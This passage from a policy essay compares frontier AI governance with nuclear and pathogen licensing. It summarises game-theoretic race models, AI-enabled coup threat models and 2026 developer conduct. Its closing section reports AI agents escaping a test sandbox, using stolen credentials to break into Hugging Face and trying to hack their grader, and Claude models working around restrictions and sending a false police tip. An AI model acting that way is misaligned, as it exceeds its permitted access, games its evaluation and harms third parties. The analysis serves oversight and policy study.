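The record does not support self-regulation alone, either. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can embarrass a company's managers, but only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. When the commission investigating the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered an institute like INPO for oil companies, its co-chairman said that it would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

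### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

Dangerous microbes resemble model weights more closely than reactors do, because a thief needs only a small sample and can grow more. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work with listed microbes and poisons, including anthrax, smallpox and ricin. Any university, company or government laboratory that wants to hold one must register.

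At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organizations and 8,902 people with approved access. The FBI checks each applicant's records, and the programme barred 18 people that year. It also carried out 196 inspections. Laboratories need permission before they transfer a sample, and must immediately report any theft, loss or release. The programme can suspend or revoke a registration, but in 2024 it did neither, though it referred 14 matters to the FBI.

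According to the programme, no laboratory worker has died from this work since it began in 2003, and there are no reported illnesses among the general public. This record is encouraging, but by the 5% convention it rules out only a yearly risk of public illness above about 13%. The oversight has also had gaps. The 2015 internal review CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins* called for faster inspection reports and noted that laboratories had no standard way to identify their riskiest work.

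The programme took much of its present form because of a crime that investigators traced to a government laboratory. In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. He was a microbiologist at the army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academies panel later found that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from.

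Before the attacks, federal rules mainly covered transfers of pathogens between laboratories. Congress then extended them to possession and introduced the FBI checks. The case shows that military employment does not rule out an attack by an insider, though one case cannot show that government laboratories are riskier than private ones. A records check probably would not have stopped a respected scientist with a long career in the field.

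### Which conditions hold for frontier models

Licensing works best when an inspector can measure the hazard, for example by weighing uranium or checking whether a pathogen is on a list. Even then, it is hard to set a threshold. The NRC applied its main security rules to quantities of five "formula kilograms" or more of bomb-usable material, although its staff admitted that 4.9 was almost as important and that a thief could steal smaller amounts several times. With AI, officials can measure the computing power used in training, but that is a poor guide to what a model can do. Tests of particular skills are a better guide, as when the open-weight model built working browser attacks. Such tests can prove that a model has a dangerous skill, but if they find none, that may only mean that the testers did not prompt the model the right way.

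A regulator also needs its own expertise. The Atomic Energy Commission had its own laboratories and experimental reactors before companies built theirs, and it was still overwhelmed once orders for reactors surged. In frontier AI, companies have most of the experts and all of the best models. With enough money and the right legal powers, a government can hire some of those experts and demand access to the models. It would have to hire ahead of the industry's growth, which the commission failed to do.

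The power to shut down a hazard would also work well for AI models that run on a company's own servers, and any law to license AI models could include it. But nobody can recall open weights once they are released, so a licence for those models would achieve very little unless it were required before release.

Frontier AI meets the liability condition least well. Developers have no shared pool that would make each pay for another's catastrophe, so they have less reason to inspect one another. A law could create such a pool, but the lack of competition between power companies would be harder to reproduce. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies that lost no customers by telling one another about their mistakes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, and the details of a safety failure may reveal how a model works.

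Slow licensing is a further difficulty. By 1970 a construction permit took more than 18 months, which was tolerable for a plant that would run for decades. A frontier model would be obsolete before a review that long was finished. Resident inspectors would suit AI better than a long review before each release, because they could follow a model through training and testing and raise problems while the company could still fix them.

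## What formal models say about one developer, a few, or many

Anyone who licenses a dangerous technology has to decide how many companies should hold a licence. Economists and AI researchers have studied that decision with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. They specify what each player can do and stands to gain or lose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. Nobody has tested any of the race models below against data on real AI developers. The models help identify what makes a race more dangerous, but their percentages follow from inputs the researchers chose.

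### Racing to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

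A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how skilled anybody is, including itself. Suppose that *n* teams all choose safety *s*, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, the probability that the AI works times how much the team prefers its own success. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

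*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams the formula gives 1, so there is no disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. When skills are public, the most skilled team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, so at enmity 1 a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 2:

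| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Their own skill | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Less enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does. Extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. At *µ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, two teams have a 3% chance of disaster and five have 1.3%, because only unskilled teams cut corners and they rarely win against four others. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. Frontier developers in 2026 are closer to the bottom row, since anyone can look up how their released models rank, and the leads are small.

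In the model, a team with no rivals would choose full safety, because cutting corners would gain it nothing. A monopoly is therefore perfectly safe by assumption. The model leaves out ignorance, carelessness and an owner who wants more output, all of which can affect a state monopoly, as Rocky Flats showed.

The table also suggests that merging companies into national projects would reduce risk only slightly if it raised enmity. When skills are public, going from five teams to two at enmity 0.5 lowers the risk from 45% to 23%. If the two remaining teams are rival governments and enmity rises to 1, the risk falls only to 42%. Governments can be bitter competitors, as they were in the Cold War arms race.

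### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn more about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Extra power improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt the two of them alike. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can then deploy it without risk.

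In one example from a formal model of a race between two states to develop AI, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has a 21% chance of causing disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the safer version. The chance that the race ends in disaster is then about 4%. If researchers cut the 21% to 16%, both states deploy the most powerful version immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17%.

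This is risk compensation, in which people take more risks when each risk is smaller. It undermines safety research only while at least one state is holding back. Once both states are deploying their most powerful versions, further safety improvements reduce the total risk. Bitter rivals are more likely to reach that point than mild ones, so safety research is more likely to help between them. Companies release frontier models every few weeks, which suggests that most safety research now helps. The warning applies to a model that its developer is withholding, because a partial fix might be just enough to justify releasing it.

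Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A developer with no hope of winning gives up, and one that has caught up can compete with a version of the technology it understands. The dangerous competitor is slightly behind, able to win by taking a gamble and desperate not to lose. Chinese developers, a few months behind the American leaders, could be in that position if their government came to see losing as intolerable. The risk would fall if they either caught up or fell hopelessly behind, so the model yields no simple rule on whether to slow a rival down. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may work better than trying to change the gap between rivals.

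### Companies, governments and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the number of companies could matter. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, which raises the chance that someone loses control of an AI and every company loses everything.

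A racing company accepts one more month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, *κ* is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the market, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The threshold rises with *N* for two reasons. Each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and each has more rivals to take the prize from. For three racing companies it is 0.083. If a common rule sets one pace for all of them, nobody can gain on anyone else, and the threshold falls to *r*, or 0.0025.

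| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to reproduce it, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves. With a starting figure of 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%.

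Setting *N* to 1 in the formula leaves just *r*, so a single developer would go exactly as slowly as three developers under a common rule. On this model, a government could get the safety benefit of a merger by regulating the pace of several private companies, without owning any of them. A voluntary pledge would be a poor substitute, because if one of three companies slows to the common-rule pace, the others cut their research only from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. But Gan leaves out foreign competitors, which would weaken a domestic rule in much the same way.

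Gan also finds risk compensation, meaning that companies race harder when they have to take more safety measures. In the model, making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk of losing control only from 75% to 54%. Gan therefore expects the race to continue as fast as before under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but no speed limit. Complete openness would work better, because if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. But loss of control is the only danger in the model, so this result leaves out misuse by outsiders, which is the main objection to publishing powerful models.

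Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more companies makes it riskier. They model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Above a certain number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). A company could therefore fully believe its own warnings and still build AGI, which counts against the charge that developers cannot believe theirs.

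Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn come closest to modelling governments and companies as different kinds of player. They consider a public project that enters the race alongside private companies and puts safety before speed. In some conditions this lowers the risk, partly because the private companies become more cautious in response. The benefit depends on the public project being cautious, so a government project under orders to beat China would just add another competitor to the race.

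Most models use interchangeable players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two identical players and lists the absence of private actors among its limitations. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write about two profit-seeking companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In practice, companies and governments would have different payoffs. A disaster costs a company its future profits, while a government also has citizens to lose, which is a reason for more caution. But a government may fear a foreign rival's victory far more than a company fears losing customers, which could make it less careful. Models can't show which effect is larger without evidence on how leaders weigh the two.

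Fudenberg and Koh ask when companies would slow down voluntarily. In their model, two companies can each change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may end both companies' profits. The companies race when the danger is low. When it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer stable, and they can sustain a safe pace out of self-interest. In between, both outcomes are stable, and the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar disagreement among scholars about states. Some treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, while others treat it as a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same.

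Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest capabilities, because a company that cheats can build up a lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information because teams in their 2013 model choose once and cannot react, so learning that a rival is close only makes them reckless. Real developers react to one another all the time, which favours the newer result and gives a reason to make companies disclose what their unreleased models can do.

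Experiments offer only a limited check on these models. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), people and language models acted as companies in a simplified race. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which cost money and moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and raised its risk of a setback if it won. Such a game can show how people respond to its rules, but it leaves out the investors, employees and regulators that a company's board has to consider.

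### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines merging all Western AGI development into a single project. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies how society might handle very advanced AI. Unlike the race models, the analysis has no equations, but it covers theft and abuse of power as well as accidents.

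One argument for merging Western AI projects is that a single project would have no Western competitors, although teams inside it might still compete. It could also pool the West's computing power and build a longer lead over China, giving it time to slow down later, at the most dangerous stage. Security would probably improve too, because there would be fewer systems to defend and the government could offer its best protection.

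Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these gains are large. Regulation could restrain a race between several companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, because companies check one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. China might respond to a merger by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the weights, or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would be hard to pause. They expect a merger to do more to prevent theft by criminals and small states than by China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would have a stronger motive after a merger.

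Their main objection is that a monopoly would concentrate power. Rival developers have the expertise to recognize each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, which spreads the benefits of AI among many people and businesses, whereas a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself. A monopoly would probably also work closely with the White House, leaving fewer independent centres of power. A company cannot choose to stop having competitors, but whoever ran a monopoly project could ignore any checks and balances the government had written into its rules.

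They conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. They would change their minds if only one project could be made secure, or if China turned out to be unable to speed up. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing the wrong goals below 10%, which is lower than many of their colleagues put it. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher has more reason to accept a monopoly in exchange for a slower race.

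Perhaps their most useful point is that a project's design matters more than the number of projects. A single project that only trained and tested models and had to share them with many companies would concentrate much less power than one that also controlled who could use them. Several companies that needed approval before training a much more capable model would race less than several unregulated ones. The foreign reaction might also be milder if other governments took part. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of unfinished papers, explores this option.

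### Seizing power with AI

Race models generally treat an AI that does what its developer wants as a success. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* that such an AI could let a small group seize control of a country, even an established democracy. Anyone who tries this today needs soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can refuse. AI that surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers could take their place. The authors identify three things that would make a coup easier:

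- AI workers that are loyal to one leader and not to the law or an institution
- hidden loyalties that a developer builds into an AI and that others fail to detect
- exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities for a few people

They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson describes three routes to a coup. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

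A president trying to seize power already commands an army and would need AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might disobey. A chief executive has the AI but no army, so the easiest route might be to sell the armed forces a system with a hidden loyalty. While the army and the AI are under separate control, each leader needs the other's help or ignorance. A state monopoly on frontier AI would give the president control of both. Private ownership offers less protection than this suggests, because a president could pressure a company or find one willing to help.

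The argument depends on AI well beyond today's, and there are no past attempts at this kind of coup to learn from. Plotters would also have to trust their own AI completely, which is risky while developers' methods for controlling an AI's goals remain imperfect. These points don't make the danger negligible, but they do make any estimate of its probability a guess.

Cotra argues that people will need AI to defend themselves against others who have it, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. They will need it to find software flaws before attackers do, spot automated fraud and stop armed drones. This defence works only while several companies sell AI of similar quality. A company with a runaway lead could keep its best system to itself and use it to design weapons that threaten the US military. Noah Smith's comparison of AI companies to warlords relies on a lead of this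 size.

Under Gan's settings, a short lead could become decisive. Going from automated engineering to superhuman science takes 18 months at full speed. Because Gan assumes that AI makes research ten times faster over that period, the first half of the progress takes 15 of those months. A company three months behind would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished.

Cotra proposes rules for companies rather than state ownership. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with an outside body checking that they do. Both rules have drawbacks. A company could no longer use a powerful model for its own research while withholding it from the public as too dangerous. And a model that obeys the law protects well against a chief executive but less well against leaders who can change the law. Cotra also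 warns that armies everywhere may come to depend on AI, and that if the systems on opposing sides had goals of their own, they might cooperate against both governments. That could happen whether companies or states owned them.

### A worked illustration

A simple calculation can combine the risk of accidents, which the race models cover, with the risk of abuse of power, which is the concern in the arguments about coups. All the figures here are invented for illustration.

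Suppose that each developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. One developer then gives a total risk of 2%. Four independent developers give 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8%, because any of them could be the one that fails. Now add abuse of power, with a 5% chance for a single holder and a 1% chance for four rivals taken together. The single developer's total is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9%, and the total for the four is 8.7%. The single developer still looks safer, but small changes can widen its advantage or reverse it:

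| Assumptions | One developer | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster only | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Disaster and abuse of power | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| As above, but the single holder's chance of abuse is 8% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Chance of abuse back at 5%, but the four developers always fail together | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| Chance of abuse back at 5%, but racing raises each rival's chance of disaster to 3% | 6.9% | 12.4% |

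The ranking reverses once the chance of abuse by the single holder exceeds about 6.8%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 5% from 8%, and it would vary with the country, the leader and the rules governing the project.

Whether developers fail independently matters just as much. Frontier developers use similar training methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so a flaw that defeats one company's precautions may defeat the others' too. The more their failures overlap, the less risk each extra developer adds. Racing, by contrast, increases the risk because it makes each developer more likely to fail. The true figure for four developers could therefore be well above or well below 8.7%, even if 2% were correct for one working alone.

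The totals also count a disaster and a seizure of power as equally bad. The case for several developers is stronger if a permanent dictatorship would be worse than most accidents, and weaker if a loss of control would kill everyone.

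## How frontier AI companies have behaved when the decisions were theirs

In most models of an AI race, companies take fewer precautions when they have rivals. Real companies have been less consistent. In 2026 Anthropic kept one powerful model from the public and delayed training another, but it also withdrew a promise to pause because its competitors had not made one. No government runs a frontier AI project, so the companies' record cannot be compared with a state's. A company's failure may be a reason for outside checks, but it cannot show that a government would have done better. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, and much of it comes from their own announcements.

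### A promise to pause, and its withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company promised in the old policy to stop training any model that passed a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Anthropic removed that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

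The new version separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. One industry-wide measure would require a developer whose models pass certain thresholds to give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the old policy had presented some of the industry-wide measures as Anthropic's own commitments. The company now says it will "strive to advance" them.

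Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge, quoted by Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it. But in Gan's race model, where the companies are equally careful, one company that slows down alone still lowers the risk, though far less than a common rule would.

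Anthropic also knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A unilateral promise is most useful when rivals have not made the same one, and the company gave up its promise in exactly that situation. In return, Anthropic (2026) offered more openness about how it makes decisions. The new policy provides for published risk reports, outside review of those reports, and rules on what the company may redact.

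Changing the policy has also become routine. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. Some of the later changes may have been improvements. But Anthropic can rewrite any safety rule it has set for itself whenever it finds the rule inconvenient, which a power company cannot do with the conditions of its reactor licence.

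### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic showed restraint by withholding a new model from the public. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anyone with access to such a model could attack these systems before their makers had repaired them.

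Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, among the launch partners. The programme started with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organizations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*.

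Anthropic chose the recipients. Most of the named partners are large American companies, and none is a public body. There are good reasons to start with them, since a repair to Windows or to an Apple phone protects a great many people. But a company was deciding who would be safe first, and the firms it was deciding about included its own suppliers, customers and competitors. Organizations left out, such as foreign hospitals, had no way to appeal.

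The programme has been much better at finding flaws than at getting them repaired. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes checking, reporting and patching flaws as the new bottleneck, although many partners now use the model to write the patches. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to software maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The ledger may omit some repairs, and flaws reported recently would not be fixed yet.

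The delay mattered because others were catching up. By November the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Building an attack from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but it means each fix now also helps attackers until users install it. Defenders had a head start of roughly seven months on this kind of attack and do not seem to have used most of it.

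Anthropic limited others' access to Mythos Preview but not its own use of the model, and it lists itself among the launch partners. It has also restricted the later Mythos models to vetted organizations, except during a period when the government forced it to withdraw one entirely. This policy reduces misuse by outsiders, but it leaves the company and its chosen partners with abilities that nobody else has, which is the situation that worries Cotra.

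### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists other measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities staff. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on improving later ones.

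Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which he conceded that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had. Nobody outside Anthropic had required it to reach that conclusion or act on it. The delay is good evidence that a private developer can hold back voluntarily, even without a binding pledge.

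Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure is so low because Anthropic's researchers will keep improving their methods until training starts in January, so the resulting model will be almost as far along as it would have been without the delay. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect.

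The 14-day wait would have more effect if it stayed in force throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how such waits would affect when superintelligence arrives. It also tests the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require of every company.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
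|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI does all AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
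| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The waits similarly achieve little, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the newest is off limits. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the estimated delays fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the offer to a driver near the edge of a canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

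All of these numbers measure only speed. Six weeks spent making the weights harder to steal could be worth a good deal even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Nobody has estimated that benefit, and nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the work succeeded.

The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seemed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% the day it announced the delay. Other news may have moved the price, but investors did not punish the decision. Still, moving senior researchers and postponing launches are real sacrifices, and Amodei says the delay will continue if progress by January is unsatisfactory. A better test would be a longer pause while a competitor was taking Anthropic's customers.

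### Anthropic's critics

Twelve days before that announcement, and one day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published an open letter against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include Nobel laureates and AI safety researchers, as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible.

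*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organizers' three charges against Anthropic. The thousand signatures do not show that the charges are true, but some can be checked. The charge that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause is correct. Another is that it presents self-improving AI to the public as a danger and to investors as a core advantage. Both descriptions can be sincere, since a technology can be dangerous and profitable, but Anthropic has just raised $81 billion from shareholders and so has a strong reason to emphasize the profits.

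The last charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, is harder to reconcile with its public position. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal safety law in most areas, and that complying with such a law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Anthropic could still have lobbied against particular bills while holding this position.

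In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends Anthropic by describing a "Race to the Top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible and then uses market pressure to spread them. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

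Mowshowitz thinks the second effect is larger, because Anthropic's example pulls rivals into both races and its own safety standard is still far too low. He also suspects that some candidates mention a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, objects on moral grounds. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under the name So8res (2026), he says he is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one could do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to end the race.

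The statement's preamble says that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence. The statement singles out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. That is a fair complaint about marketing, but not evidence that Anthropic takes greater risks than OpenAI or Google, since a developer that never made a pledge could not have broken one.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

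Employees are one of the few checks on a company that has no outside supervisor, because they see problems first and may report them. In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

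OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but it gave no details. The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter to the company's safety bodies. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the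 company's short-term interests.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation. A company may have good reasons to limit what its staff tell even an evaluator, since details of a model's training are valuable to competitors. But OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate a serious incident, and an investigator will learn less if staff think they could lose their jobs over how they talk to it. The three researchers, who are not neutral witnesses, say that former colleagues have already become afraid to speak.

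State control would not obviously protect such people better. A weapons scientist who passed secret designs to an outside group could go to prison. The OpenAI researchers lost their jobs, but within days they were able to put their case to the public.

### Accidents and break-ins

The incident METR had investigated was the most serious known accident at a frontier developer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information that would help them with a task. According to Amodei's September essay, they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

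Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although he runs OpenAI's main competitor, he wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if OpenAI's accident had happened to it.

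In October Anthropic described some of its own incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, which Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

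These accidents came from the way models behave after training. A government laboratory that used the same methods would probably have produced agents with the same faults, so the incidents are a stronger argument for stricter testing than for a change of owner. Ownership might matter in what happens after an accident. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, about a month after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas historians waited decades for declassified documents on the bombs that fell at Goldsboro. But the agents had broken into another company, which would have made the accident hard to hide. The public cannot know how many accidents have stayed inside a developer's own systems.

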